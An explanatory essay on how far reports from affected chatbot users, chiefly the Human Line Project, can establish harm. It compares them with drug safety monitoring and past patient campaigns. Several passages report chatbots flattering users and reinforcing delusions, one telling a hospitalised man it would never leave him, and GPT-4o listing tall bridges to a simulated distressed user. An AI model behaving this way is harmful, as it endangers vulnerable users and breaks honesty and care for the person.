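# Affected user communities as evidence of harm from deployed AI chatbots

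## Harm reports from chatbot users, and how drug harms are found

Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok every week. Some users and relatives say the conversations seriously harmed them. In their accounts, a chatbot went along with a user's false belief for weeks, and the user ended up in hospital or lost a marriage. Some of these people have formed groups that collect accounts, keep chat logs and press companies and governments to act, much as patients' groups have done over drugs and diseases. Such a group is an affected community, meaning people (or their relatives) who organise around a harm they attribute to the same product or disease. How much its evidence can prove is an open question. Medicine has long faced the same question, since many drug harms are discovered only after the drug is on sale.

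*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project has the largest collection of chat logs outside those held by the AI companies. Etienne Brisson, a business coach in his twenties from Trois-Rivières, Quebec, started the project because of his uncle. In March 2025 the uncle wrote to the family that he had built a sentient AI, capable of love, on top of ChatGPT. Within a week he had cut off everyone except Brisson. According to *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025), he had no history of mental illness, but he seemed not to have eaten or slept for days when the police found him and took him to a psychiatric hospital for three weeks. He kept writing to the chatbot from there, and it replied that it would never leave him.

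Brisson wanted to know whether this was an isolated event. He wrote two questionnaires and sent them to people who had posted about similar experiences, mostly on Reddit. Patriquin puts the number of recipients at over 100. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), Brisson recalls messaging about 25 people in the first week. The figures could both be right if the 25 were the first batch, but neither account includes that detail. In both accounts, he received about ten replies in the first week, six of which described a hospitalisation or a death.

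The replies showed Brisson that his uncle was not the only one affected, but six out of ten is not a rate of harm among chatbot users. He had written only to people who were already posting about AI delusions, and those with the worst stories probably had the most reason to answer.

Accounts differ on when the group began. Patriquin dates the launch to the end of March 2025, while Harrison Dupré, in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, and a later report in Futurism put it in the summer. The group probably began by collecting stories and added the support group some months later, since Allan Brooks, one of the support group's first four members, had his crisis only in May 2025. Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, spent three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that the two of them had invented mathematics that could break encryption. Members call an episode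 like this a spiral, short for delusional spiral, which is a long exchange in which user and chatbot build up and reinforce a false belief.

The founders talked on Reddit until the chat grew unwieldy, then moved to Discord, which has text channels and group calls. Harrison Dupré counted around two dozen active members in July 2025 and nearly 200 a few months later. Daily Sabah reported 300 around May 2026, and The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reported about 400 in the middle of that year. Most members either went through a spiral themselves ("spiralers", in the group's slang) or watched a relative or friend go through one. A few mental health professionals and AI researchers have also joined. The two main groups don't always get on, since a man fresh out of a spiral may still speak of his chatbot with reverence, which is hard to listen to for someone whose wife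 has left because of her own chatbot. The moderators therefore gave families their own channel. They also began interviewing applicants by video call after several people in crisis joined and posted long, often AI-written defences of their delusions.

Besides consoling people, the group refers them to counsellors, lawyers and journalists, and passes stories and data to academics. Brooks is one of several plaintiffs who sued OpenAI in November 2025, after Brisson introduced him to the lawyers. Brisson told Patriquin (2026, *AI chatbots often encourage delusions and self-harm, study finds*) that the group also supplied 12 of the 19 people whose chat logs a Stanford team analysed.

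The group's staff and volunteers, about 15 people in late 2025, still look for new cases by searching Reddit and other forums and sending out questionnaires. Other people find the group through the press. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation published in The Observer, describes a sign-maker in the west of England whom doctors had detained a few months after he started using Grok. After recovering, he saw a news story about Brisson and called him. According to The Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*, the BBC spoke to 14 people who reported delusions after using AI, some of whom had also joined the group.

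Brisson's count of cases has grown as follows.

| Date | Number | What the source counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2025 | more than 240 | documented cases | Patriquin |
| late 2025 | nearly 250 | individual claims of harm | Harrison Dupré |
| March 2026 | 350 | cases submitted | Futurism |
| 19 March 2026 | 357 | people helped | Patriquin |
| 16 April 2026 | 376 | self-reported psychiatric emergencies | Pulitzer Center |
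| early May 2026 | 414 | cases, from 31 countries | The Asia Business Daily, after the BBC |
| 8 June 2026 | almost 450 | stories of delusional spirals, from 31 countries | Mills Rodrigo |

The count rises steadily, but journalists have used different labels for the cases on what looks like one running list. A "claim of harm" can be a ruined marriage with no doctor involved, while a "psychiatric emergency" suggests a hospital visit, so anyone who quotes the 376 as emergencies is probably claiming too much. The list grew by about one case a day up to November 2025 and at about the same rate from then until June 2026, even though OpenAI had changed its models in the meantime and ChatGPT had gained users. That steady rate may reflect how many cases a small staff can find and process, so it can't be used to tell whether the harm was growing or shrinking.

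### What developers test before release

A pre-release evaluation is any test that a developer runs before a chatbot's general release. The cheapest kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers can use it to compare versions of a chatbot, but it covers only situations that somebody thought to write down, and most benchmarks test only one reply or a few.

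Academics build similar tests. Jared Moore, a doctoral student at Stanford, and colleagues tested several commercial chatbots with simulated mental health scenarios. Mills Rodrigo reports that the chatbots responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts 80% of the time. In one case, the simulated user mentioned losing a job and asked for New York bridges taller than 25 metres. OpenAI's GPT-4o model offered sympathy and then listed bridges. Researchers can catch this failure with a test because it happens in a single exchange. Moore later decided that simulations weren't enough and looked for logs of real conversations.

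In expert testing, clinicians or other specialists talk to the model and judge its replies. They can notice a reply that is accurate in every sentence and still wrong for the person asking. But there are few of them, they have hours or days rather than months, and they are not losing touch with reality themselves. In red-teaming, testers or other AI models try to provoke bad behaviour. If they succeed, they show that a failure is possible but learn little about how often ordinary users will encounter it. If they find nothing, they may have tested for the wrong problems.

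Real users are first involved when the developer gives a new version to perhaps 1% of them and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI said in late 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and 1% of that is 8 million people, far more than any drug trial enrols. But the developer mostly records what happens inside the product, such as how long people stay, whether they return and which replies they rate highly. The trial can therefore miss harms that occur elsewhere, such as a hospital admission or a divorce.

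Worse, a person in a spiral can seem delighted with the chatbot. A member of the Human Line who had believed he was talking to a digital god told Michigan Public that he "got dopamine from every prompt". Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the facts, may well raise the ratings that such a trial measures. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

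The other difficulty is time, because users often talk to a chatbot for months before anything goes visibly wrong. Brooks's spiral took three weeks. Another member told Harrison Dupré that his lasted six months and, at its peak, ran from six in the morning until two at night. BetaKit's *Mila researchers target "AI psychosis" amid concerns about chatbots' mental health impact* reports that a team building chatbot safety tests at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, sees getting real-world data on how conversations drift towards psychosis as its biggest challenge. The affected community has data of this kind.

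### Why drug trials miss harms

Drug trials are larger and slower than most chatbot tests, and they still miss harms. They often leave out pregnant women, the very old and people who take several other medicines, all of whom may use the drug once it is on sale. Many trials end before slow harms can appear. Investigators are also better at recording the outcomes they planned to look for. Even a trial without these faults may have too few participants to detect a rare harm.

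Suppose a drug seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000, and the manufacturer tests it on 3,000 people. The chance that none of them is harmed is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.74, so the trial has only about a 26% chance of showing the harm even once. If 10 million people then take the drug, about 1,000 will be harmed.

The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for interpreting a study that finds no cases of a harm. If none of *n* people were harmed, one can be 95% confident that the harm's true rate is below about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Zero cases among 3,000 patients is therefore consistent with a harm as common as 1 in 1,000. By the same rule, a trial would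 need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000.

Investigators may see a case without recognising that the drug caused it, because people fall ill without the drug too. A harm's background rate is how often it occurs in people who were not exposed to the product. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 would develop the illness during the trial anyway, and the drug adds another 1 in 10,000. Among 3,000 patients taking the drug, investigators should expect 3.3 cases instead of 3, a difference too small to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, they would need roughly 1.6 million people taking the drug and another 1.6 million not taking it. A harm with almost no background rate, such as a rare birth defect, can be noticed after a few cases, but an increase in a common one, such as depression, can go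 unnoticed for years.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 1 user in 1,400, which drug safety specialists would still class as rare, but it is seven times as common as the 1-in-10,000 harm in the example above. A trial on 3,000 ordinary users would have nearly a 90% chance of including at least one such person in a given week. But a tester who came across one would have had little cause for alarm, since some people in any large population become psychotic or manic, with or without a chatbot. Sample size is a major reason that drug trials miss harms, but the background rate explains more here.

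### Reports, signals and rates

Because of these limits, drug regulators keep collecting evidence after approval. Their basic evidence is the spontaneous report, an unsolicited account of a suspected harm from a patient, a user or a professional such as a doctor. One report usually proves little, but several similar reports, or a single very unusual one, may amount to a signal. A signal is information suggesting a possible new harm that deserves investigation, but it doesn't prove that the product causes the harm.

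These terms only partly fit the Human Line's files. The sign-maker who called Brisson made something close to a spontaneous report, although a news story had prompted him. The first ten replies Brisson received were answers to a questionnaire. Drug safety specialists separate such solicited reports from spontaneous ones because the collector's choice of whom to ask affects which reports come in. The replies can still be true, but the mix of cases on the list depends partly on where the staff have been looking.

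A list of cases also lacks a denominator, the number of people exposed, so it can't give a rate of harm. Dividing the group's 450 stories by ChatGPT's weekly users, which Mills Rodrigo puts at over 900 million, gives a reassuring but meaningless figure of about 1 in 2 million. Some of the 450 used other chatbots, and nobody knows how many people had a spiral but never heard of the Quebec support group.

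Hospital records can provide a denominator, which the Human Line lacks. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more incoming patients with delusions related to AI, which prompted them to search the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that they found AI-induced psychosis to be rare overall and most common among patients in a first episode of psychosis. The records cover only psychiatric patients, so the study leaves out chatbot users who never see a psychiatrist.

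### Discovery, cause and size

Arguments about affected communities often go wrong because people use "evidence of harm" for three claims that need different kinds of proof. The claims are that a community has discovered a harm, that it has shown what caused the harm, and that it has measured how large the harm is.

Discovering a harm requires the least evidence. Somebody has to describe a failure mode, a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, clearly enough for others to look for it. A handful of cases can be enough if the accounts come from strangers and agree in unusual details. A man in upstate New York, still convinced that he had to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, was a few paragraphs into a newspaper article about Brooks when he realised that the same thing had happened to him. That sort of recognition is decent evidence of a pattern, though it would be weaker if he had read the article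 before his delusion began.

Showing that a chatbot caused harm requires showing what would have happened without it. Harrison Dupré describes a successful professional in his early thirties who was in an all-consuming relationship with ChatGPT and was also addicted to methamphetamine, which can cause paranoia and psychosis on its own. His mother, who flew out to help him, may be right that the chatbot fed his delusions, but we cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the drug's using her account alone. Cases without a psychiatric history, such as those of Brisson's uncle and Brooks, do not settle the question either, because some people have a first episode in middle age for other reasons.

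Measuring how common a harm is requires a fixed definition of a case, a way of finding cases that doesn't depend on who comes forward, and a denominator. OpenAI's 0.07% estimate has a denominator, but according to Pulitzer Center, the company has not disclosed how it defines or detects AI-associated delusions, and even members of its advisory council on well-being do not know how it reached the figure. The estimate also doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the symptoms, because it counts users who show signs of psychosis or mania, including any who would have shown them without using ChatGPT.

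A person can consistently accept that the Human Line found a real problem, doubt that ChatGPT caused a given member's breakdown, and have no idea how common such breakdowns are. The stories aren't wrong just because no rate can be calculated from 450 of them. But even if a member proves that her husband's spiral was real, that doesn't show that there are half a million people like him.

People hold roughly four views on how far to trust harm reports from chatbot users. Some think affected people find harms first, because they live with the product and see what happens after the conversation ends. Sceptics reply that self-selected testimony misleads, because the people who come forward may differ from other users and can sincerely blame the wrong thing. A third group thinks company data and better tests are enough, because a developer can search millions of conversations and find failures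 without waiting for complaints. A fourth group wants to use the reports, provided that somebody collects them by fixed rules, counts them properly and has the power to act on the findings.

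## The view that affected people find harms first

People who live with a drug or a chatbot see much more of it than the people who test it. Those who trust affected communities most add that harmed people notice things no test was designed to look for. They also say that harmed people compare cases across clinics and products, while a doctor mostly sees her own patients and a company mostly sees its own users, and that they persist after the experts have moved on because they are still ill or still looking after someone who is. If all this is true, an affected community will often describe a harm before any professional does. The argument does not address the harm's cause or size.

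### From Woburn to patients' organisations

Phil Brown, a sociologist of medicine and the environment, coined "popular epidemiology" for what he saw in Woburn, Massachusetts, where an unusual number of children had developed leukaemia. Discover's *The Lifesaving Work of the Man Behind "A Civil Action"* reports that the mother of one sick boy first led the residents, who believed that chemicals from local factories had contaminated their water. Their campaign reminded Brown of Love Canal in New York State, where residents had assessed contamination in their own neighbourhood and challenged the government and the companies they held responsible.

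In *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination*, Brown defines popular epidemiology as the process by which lay people gather data and "direct and marshal the knowledge and resources of experts" to understand a disease, treat it, prevent further cases and remove the contaminants responsible. Experts have a large part in this process, because residents bring the cases and the question, then find people who can test it.

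Brown also argues that lay people and professionals disagree about what counts as good data and what level of statistical significance to require. Suppose, for example, that a town would normally expect one case of childhood leukaemia in ten years, and polluted water doubles the risk. Scientists conventionally want a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, which here means at least four cases. The polluted town has only about a 14% chance of seeing that many, so a scientist who follows this rule would miss the effect of the pollution about six times out of seven.

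A family deciding whether to drink the water can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a journal would accept, because a missed hazard may kill a child, while a false alarm only means buying some bottled water. This is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger. An unpolluted town would still have two or more cases about 26% of the time.

*Evidence-based activism*, by Rabeharisoa, Moreira and Akrich, describes a more settled kind of group. It draws on studies of organisations in France, Ireland, Portugal and the UK that deal with rare diseases, Alzheimer's disease, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and childbirth. Earlier patients' organisations mostly helped members cope or lobbied for their interests. The AIDS activists of the 1980s and 1990s went further and learned enough science to argue with researchers about treatment. Evidence-based activists extend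 this approach to any knowledge that affects how people understand and handle a health problem, including public health research and legal expertise.

A group of affected people collects experiences from membership forms, helplines, internet forums and its own surveys. It turns them into experiential knowledge, which is what people know about a condition or product from living with it. It then combines this with the published work of doctors and scientists, so that officials and researchers can see why the problem concerns them too. This often reveals "undone science", or questions that nobody has studied. In Ireland, for example, a maternity campaign that the Health Ministry did not recognise still raised problems with maternity care by surveying women about their experiences of childbirth services.

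These groups usually work with doctors and health authorities. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the European Union's account of the underlying project, says they place themselves inside the "medical collective" they want to influence.

Rabeharisoa and colleagues think these groups usually begin with inquiry, and that their causes, and even their members' sense of who they are, come out of it. Sceptics often suspect instead that campaigners start from a conclusion and collect stories to fit. The model describes groups that begin with inquiry but doesn't show how many do. A group may also begin with an open question and become attached to an answer later, as happened with Lyme disease.

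### Users who test software

Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, apply a similar argument to software. Auditing an algorithm means querying it repeatedly and inferring from the outputs how it works and whom it might harm. Researchers and companies do this formally, while in everyday algorithm auditing ordinary users do it as they use the product, often without intending to audit anything.

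Shen and colleagues give several reasons why formal audits miss problems. Some failures appear only in social settings that are hard to simulate, or when people use a product in ways its makers did not foresee. Auditors may also lack the background to see that an output is offensive. One company's team spent many months removing racial and gender bias from an image-captioning system. After launch, the team learned that the system was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

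Their best example began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague whose face Zoom had failed to recognise. Twitter automatically cropped pictures for its previews, and the preview showed only the lighter-skinned man. He swapped the two sides of the picture and got the same result. Another user put Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When somebody suggested that the software might be picking out McConnell's red tie, the tester swapped the ties, and McConnell still appeared. Users also tried different backgrounds, contrast levels, cartoon characters and dogs. Twitter said that it had tested the system for bias before using it.

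Twitter employees then ran a larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They sorted photographs of celebrities into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pairing of groups, they joined two random photographs side by side 10,000 times and recorded which one contained the point that the software scored as most eye-catching. Without bias, the software would pick each group half the time. It picked white people more often than Black people and, by a wider margin, women more often than men. It picked a white woman over a Black man 63.5% of the time.

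The users had therefore found a real disparity that Twitter's own testing had missed. But the most widely shared pictures alone would have made it look much larger than it was, and few users had noticed the bigger gap between the sexes. The racial gap also depended on how the test was set up. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. They suspect lighter skin stood out against the dark backgrounds common in their photographs. One Twitter user had run 92 trials on a plain white background and found a preference for Black faces.

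Yee and colleagues found less support for another complaint, in which some users said that the software cropped women's pictures to show their bodies instead of their heads. They checked 100 pictures of each sex, choosing tall ones in which the crop might miss the head. It did so in no more than three of each hundred, usually because of something like a number on a sports jersey, and the pattern was the same for men and women. The check was small and can't rule out a problem in other kinds of picture. The researchers still recommended dropping this method of cropping and giving users more control, partly because a fairness score can't capture how it feels to have software crop you out of your own photograph.

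The attention a complaint receives is a poor guide to whether it is right. From about 2011, small-business owners suspected that the review site Yelp hid favourable reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forums, and some customers posted test reviews to see whether they would stay visible. Others thought the filter hid reviews by people with few friends and no profile picture, which could have produced much the same pattern. The owners never proved their case, and their lawsuits failed. The US Federal Trade Commission nonetheless received nearly 700 complaints about Yelp (Shen and colleagues call them lawsuits, but the article they cite counts complaints).

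Users of the hotel site Booking.com had a much stronger case. Guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question found that the resulting score was still 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could check this by filling in the form. The complaint got little publicity, perhaps because the guests could not talk to one another on the site and had less to lose than the business owners. Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1.

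Shen and colleagues distinguish instance-based audits from comparison-based ones, which helps explain the difference. In an instance-based audit, one output is enough to justify a complaint. When a programmer found that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends as "gorillas", he didn't need to show how often it happened. A comparison-based audit has to show a pattern across many cases. When Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney noticed that a search for her own name brought up an advertisement about arrest records, she had to search for many other names to find out whether Black-sounding ones did so more often. Affected people are well placed to supply instances, such as a chat log in which a chatbot encourages a suicidal user. Showing that chatbots make people psychotic requires a comparison.

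The 15 cases show that users can find what formal audits miss, but not how often they do. The researchers started from well-known stories and searched news and social media for more, so they were unlikely to find complaints that led to nothing or problems that auditors had quietly fixed. At least three of the "everyday users", including Sweeney, were researchers who came across a problem by accident and then studied it with formal methods.

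### Lyme disease

Polly Murray, of Lyme, Connecticut, had been ill on and off since the 1960s with rashes, swollen knees, stiff joints and sore throats. *Lyme Disease* (Aronowitz, 1991) reports that she had consulted more than 24 doctors without getting an adequate explanation. Her sons and neighbours then developed similar symptoms, and in the autumn of 1975 she called the state health department. She listed over 40 cases, according to *Polly Murray sounded the alarm for mysterious illness now named Lyme disease*, an obituary published by a patients' group.

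Another mother, Judith Mensch, called separately. Doctors had diagnosed her daughter and other local children with juvenile rheumatoid arthritis, which is rare and doesn't normally occur in outbreaks. Global Lyme Alliance's *The mothers who spoke up* quotes her 1976 comments to The New York Times. She thought four children with arthritis on one street were too many to be a coincidence, so she had started calling other parents to ask about their children.

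Mensch was right about the odds. *Hitchhiker's Guide to Borrelia burgdorferi*, a review of research on the disease, gives the rate of juvenile rheumatoid arthritis as about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a street with 40 children would have 0.004 cases on average. If cases occur independently, the chance of four or more is about 1 in 100 billion. Mensch noticed her street only because it had so many cases, so we should also consider the chance that any street would have that many. Even with a million such streets in the country, that chance is only about 1 in 100,000. A parent with a telephone could detect this harm because its background rate was so low and the cases were so close together.

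The state passed the reports to Allen Steere, a rheumatologist in training at Yale University. He and his colleagues surveyed parents, doctors and school nurses and identified 39 children and 12 adults with inflamed joints. About a quarter remembered having a spreading rash beforehand. The illness usually began in summer or early autumn and affected members of the same family in different years. These patterns and the rural setting suggested that an insect or a tick was spreading the disease, as Steere recalled in a paper also titled *Lyme Disease*. When the team followed 12 new patients who had the rash, seven developed arthritis. In 1982 Willy Burgdorfer and colleagues reported a spiral-shaped bacterium in ticks. *Discovery of the Lyme Disease Agent*, by two of his co-authors, dates the proof that it caused the disease to 1983, when researchers recovered it from patients.

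Dermatologists at a Navy medical centre in nearby Groton also noticed something in the summer of 1975, when they saw several patients with the same rash. They recognised it as erythema chronicum migrans, which European doctors had been describing since about 1910, and concluded that an insect or tick was spreading an infection. They treated their patients with antibiotics, apparently with success. Aronowitz suggests that their report attracted little interest because they thought they were seeing an obscure but known disease and did not investigate it as an outbreak.

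The mothers had a better idea than the Navy doctors of how many people had the disease, though the doctors had a better idea of what it was. Murray and Mensch could not have identified a bacterium by collecting cases, but without them the Yale team would not have looked for children with arthritis.

The professionals made mistakes too. The Yale researchers first suspected a virus, and they generally withheld antibiotics in the first and third summers of their work. They cited 12 earlier studies that supported antibiotics for the rash and only one that didn't, yet they treated the question as unsettled. Aronowitz attributes this partly to their belief that they had found a new disease, which made decades of European dermatology seem less relevant. They had some reason for caution, since the older studies had no control groups, but some of their patients probably went untreated longer than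 necessary.

Murray kept recording cases for years. *The haunting legacy of Lyme, Connecticut*, published by the same patients' group as the obituary, describes her papers, in which she noted 22 neighbours with heart problems, 26 with neurological symptoms and at least seven with psychosis or depression. The article criticises Steere's first announcements, in 1976 and 1977, for mentioning none of the most serious symptoms. This is partly unfair, because one of the patients on her lists died in 1991, long after those announcements. But Murray was right that the disease could affect more than joints, and later research confirmed that it can damage the heart and the nervous system.

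Her lists also include a nursing-home patient with the note "Alzheimer's? Stroke? Lyme?", and the method begins to fail with cases like this. By the late 1980s, many people with fatigue, pain and poor concentration believed they had chronic Lyme disease, a lasting infection that antibiotics had not cleared. Murray sided with them, and in 1989 she wrote in a medical publication that most hard-to-diagnose patients might have a tick-related illness, especially in areas with many infected ticks. She added that the bacteria might trigger many diseases with no known cause.

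Lyme disease can cause long-lasting symptoms, and many of the first arthritis cases were late stages of the infection. But blood tests could not establish who had the disease. A positive result showed only that someone had been exposed to the bacterium at some point, and different laboratories could disagree about the same patient. A negative result was not conclusive either, because one study suggested that early antibiotics could stop the body from producing the antibodies the test detects. A patient who felt sure of the diagnosis could therefore explain away any result. Steere thought doctors could still diagnose the late disease reliably if they required an objective sign, such as a swollen joint.

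Murray had been right once when two dozen doctors could not help her, so she had little reason to defer to them now. But the new claim was much harder to check by collecting cases. Arthritis in four children on one street is very unusual, whereas fatigue and aching joints are common everywhere, including in places with many ticks. Hundreds of people in an area could be tired and have had the infection, even if the infection had not caused their tiredness.

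In *Two Controlled Trials of Antibiotic Treatment in Patients with Persistent Symptoms and a History of Lyme Disease*, Klempner and colleagues (2001) tested the treatment that followed from the theory. They gave patients either 90 days of antibiotics or a placebo, and the antibiotic group did no better. This counts heavily against the idea that more antibiotics would cure these patients, though it doesn't mean that they were well or that they imagined their symptoms.

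The Infectious Diseases Society of America, a professional body, advised against long courses of antibiotics. Advocacy groups took the dispute outside medicine by asking Connecticut's attorney general to investigate the society's guidelines under competition law, and he did. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* gives the advocates' account, and its first author helped to devise the legal argument. A review panel upheld the guidelines in 2010. The same persistence that had helped to uncover Lyme disease in 1975 was now sustaining a claim that the best trials did not support.

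### Paroxetine withdrawal

The antidepressant paroxetine went on sale in Britain in 1991 as Seroxat. Doctors were the first to officially report its withdrawal symptoms, and by 1993 they had reported enough cases for the drug regulator to mention the problem in its bulletin. *Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitor Discontinuation Syndrome* (Rosenbaum et al., 1998) reports a trial in which researchers secretly replaced patients' antidepressants with a placebo for five to eight days. About two thirds of those on paroxetine developed withdrawal symptoms, compared with about one in seven on fluoxetine (Prozac), which leaves the body more slowly. Fluoxetine's manufacturer paid for the study, but the difference was too large to dismiss for that reason.

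Patients added an account of how bad withdrawal from paroxetine (Seroxat) could be. In October 2002 the BBC's Panorama broadcast *The Secrets of Seroxat*, and viewers sent in 1,374 emails. Charles Medawar, a drug safety campaigner, and Andrew Herxheimer, a clinical pharmacologist, analysed them with two of the programme's journalists in *Paroxetine, Panorama and User Reporting of ADRs* (2002). Viewers described sensations like electric shocks in the head, and some reported violent or suicidal impulses when their dose changed. Many had tried to stop and failed, although the patient leaflet at the time stated that they could not become addicted.

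Medawar and Herxheimer then compared the emails with the reports that professionals had sent to the regulator, at a time when British patients could not report directly. Many of the professionals' reports gave only a short clinical label. The patients explained what a symptom felt like, how soon it began after a missed or reduced dose, and how it affected their work and families. The timing is useful evidence because a symptom that appears within days of stopping the drug and disappears soon after restarting it is more likely to be withdrawal than a return of depression, which usually takes longer to develop. Electric-shock sensations also suggest withdrawal, since they are not a typical symptom of depression.

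The emails could not show how many users had severe withdrawal, since they came from people who had just watched a programme about the problem. Some of the writers may also have been describing a relapse. *Incidence of Antidepressant Discontinuation Symptoms* (Henssler et al., 2024) pooled 79 studies of various antidepressants and found that about 31% of people who stopped an antidepressant reported symptoms, as did about 17% of those who stopped a placebo. Roughly half of the symptoms people report on stopping may therefore have causes other than the drug, such as expecting to feel ill.

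The manufacturer dropped its assurance about addiction in 2003, but guidance for doctors took much longer to change. In 2004 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes England's clinical guidelines, described withdrawal symptoms as usually mild and over in about a week, but acknowledged they could be severe. In October 2019, 17 years after the emails, it revised the guidance to recognise that some people have severe symptoms for much longer. Doctors had already found this harm, so the claim that affected people find harms first needs amending here. Patients recognised how serious the harm could be, and kept saying so until the guidance changed.

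### Long Covid

Patients have a stronger claim to have been first to identify long Covid, the symptoms that can last for months after a coronavirus infection. Early in 2020, health authorities were telling people that a mild case would last about two weeks. Some people who had never needed hospital care were still ill after two months. They had trouble convincing doctors, partly because many countries were saving scarce tests for hospital patients, so people who had stayed at home had no proof of infection. Some doctors put the symptoms down to anxiety.

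Felicity Callard, a geographer, and Elisa Perego, an archaeologist, both had long Covid. Their paper *How and Why Patients Made Long Covid* (2021) traces how patients found one another through social media, support groups and newspaper articles. Perego first used the hashtag #LongCovid in May 2020 for her own illness, which came and went and seemed to move through phases. The name was short and didn't commit anyone to a theory of the cause. It also challenged the official division of cases into mild and severe, because a "mild" case could leave someone unable to work. By August, patients were meeting with the World Health Organization. Callard and Perego argue that long Covid may be the first illness that patients made by finding one another on Twitter.

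The patients who say they identified long Covid first had an interest in that account, but the dates support them. Doctors already knew that other infections could leave lasting fatigue, and some would surely have noticed the same after Covid. Patients noticed it first because they could compare cases across countries within days, while a hospital clinic would have seen few people who had never been admitted. Several patients were also doctors or researchers and knew how to get the attention of journals and officials.

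A group of patients with research skills then surveyed people whose illness had begun before June 2020 and lasted more than 28 days (Davis et al., 2021, *Characterizing Long COVID in an International Cohort*). They recruited 3,762 people from 56 countries, mainly through online support groups and social media. The questionnaire covered 203 symptoms in ten organ systems, and the researchers followed 66 of them month by month over seven months. A doctor who expected a lung disease would not have asked about most of these symptoms.

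Respondents averaged about 56 symptoms over the course of the illness. After six months, the most common were fatigue, cognitive problems and post-exertional malaise, in which symptoms worsen after physical or mental effort. About 86% had relapses, often after exercise, mental activity or stress. About 45% had cut their working hours, and another 22% were not working because of the illness. The finding about exertion was immediately useful because doctors often advise people recovering from an illness to build up their exercise.

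The survey could not show how common long Covid was. More than 91% of respondents took, or seemed likely to take, over 35 weeks to recover, but people who had recovered quickly were either ineligible or unlikely to be reading a support group. Only 1,020 of the 3,762 respondents had tested positive for the virus or its antibodies. Tests were hard to get, so many of the others were probably infected too, but some may have had another illness. The survey also had no comparison group, so the researchers could not tell which of the 203 symptoms were more common after Covid than without it.

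*Persistence of Somatic Symptoms after COVID-19 in the Netherlands* (Ballering and colleagues, 2022) included a comparison group. It drew on a long-running health study whose participants had been filling in symptom questionnaires since early in the pandemic, in many cases before they were infected. Three to five months after Covid, 21.4% of patients had at least one core symptom that had become substantially worse, compared with 8.7% of similar people without a diagnosed infection. Subtracting the background rate leaves 12.7%, or about one patient in eight. That is far below what the support groups' experience suggests, but it still amounts to millions of people.

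## The view that self-selected testimony misleads

Long Covid patients were right about what had made them ill, but sceptics are more interested in groups that got the cause wrong. Few sceptics think the members are lying. They reason that a person can be right that she is ill and wrong about why, since she feels the illness but has to work out the cause. People often work it out from timing, which suggests false causes when a common event and a common illness tend to happen at the same age. People who share a suspicion then find one another, compare accounts, and may come to remember their own cases the way the group tells them. Sceptics also hold that expectation alone can cause real symptoms, such as headache or nausea, which doctors call the nocebo effect.

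If these premises are right, a hundred matching accounts may be little better evidence than one, because the people who gave them were not independent witnesses. A group also hears little from people who used the same product without trouble. But the premises only describe what can happen, and showing that a particular group is wrong requires comparing people who used the product with people who did not.

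### The MMR vaccine and autism

In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues at the Royal Free medical school in London published a paper in The Lancet about 12 children with developmental problems. According to the paper, the parents of eight linked their child's first behavioural symptoms to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, and those symptoms had all appeared within 14 days of the injection, after an average of 6.3 days.

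Coincidence alone would produce many such cases. Some autistic children regress, losing words or other skills they had gained. Farrington (2001) noted that this typically happens at about the age when children get the MMR vaccine. Around 600,000 British children a year were getting a first dose, most of them in their second year of life. If 1 in 1,000 would become autistic with or without the vaccine, and their parents first noticed something on a random day of that second year, then about 600 × 14/365, or 23 children a year, would show their first signs within a fortnight of the injection by chance.

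A campaign looking for such families can easily find eight. In *Secrets of the MMR scare*, the journalist Brian Deer traced how the 12 families reached Wakefield. An anti-vaccine campaign had sent him the first mother, two other families knew her, and campaigners had advised two more. Another mother began to blame the vaccine four years after her son had it, when a parent of two other children in the study made her suspicious. "It was like a jigsaw puzzle", she told the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors.

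The paper had bigger problems than the parents, however. A solicitor preparing a lawsuit against the vaccine's manufacturers was paying Wakefield, and Deer found that the published timings often disagreed with the medical records. The first mother told Deer that her son's head-banging had begun about six months after the injection, while the paper gave two weeks. A father produced records showing that his son's symptoms had started a month before the injection. Both parents' accounts fitted the vaccine theory less well than the published versions did. The Lancet retracted the paper in 2010.

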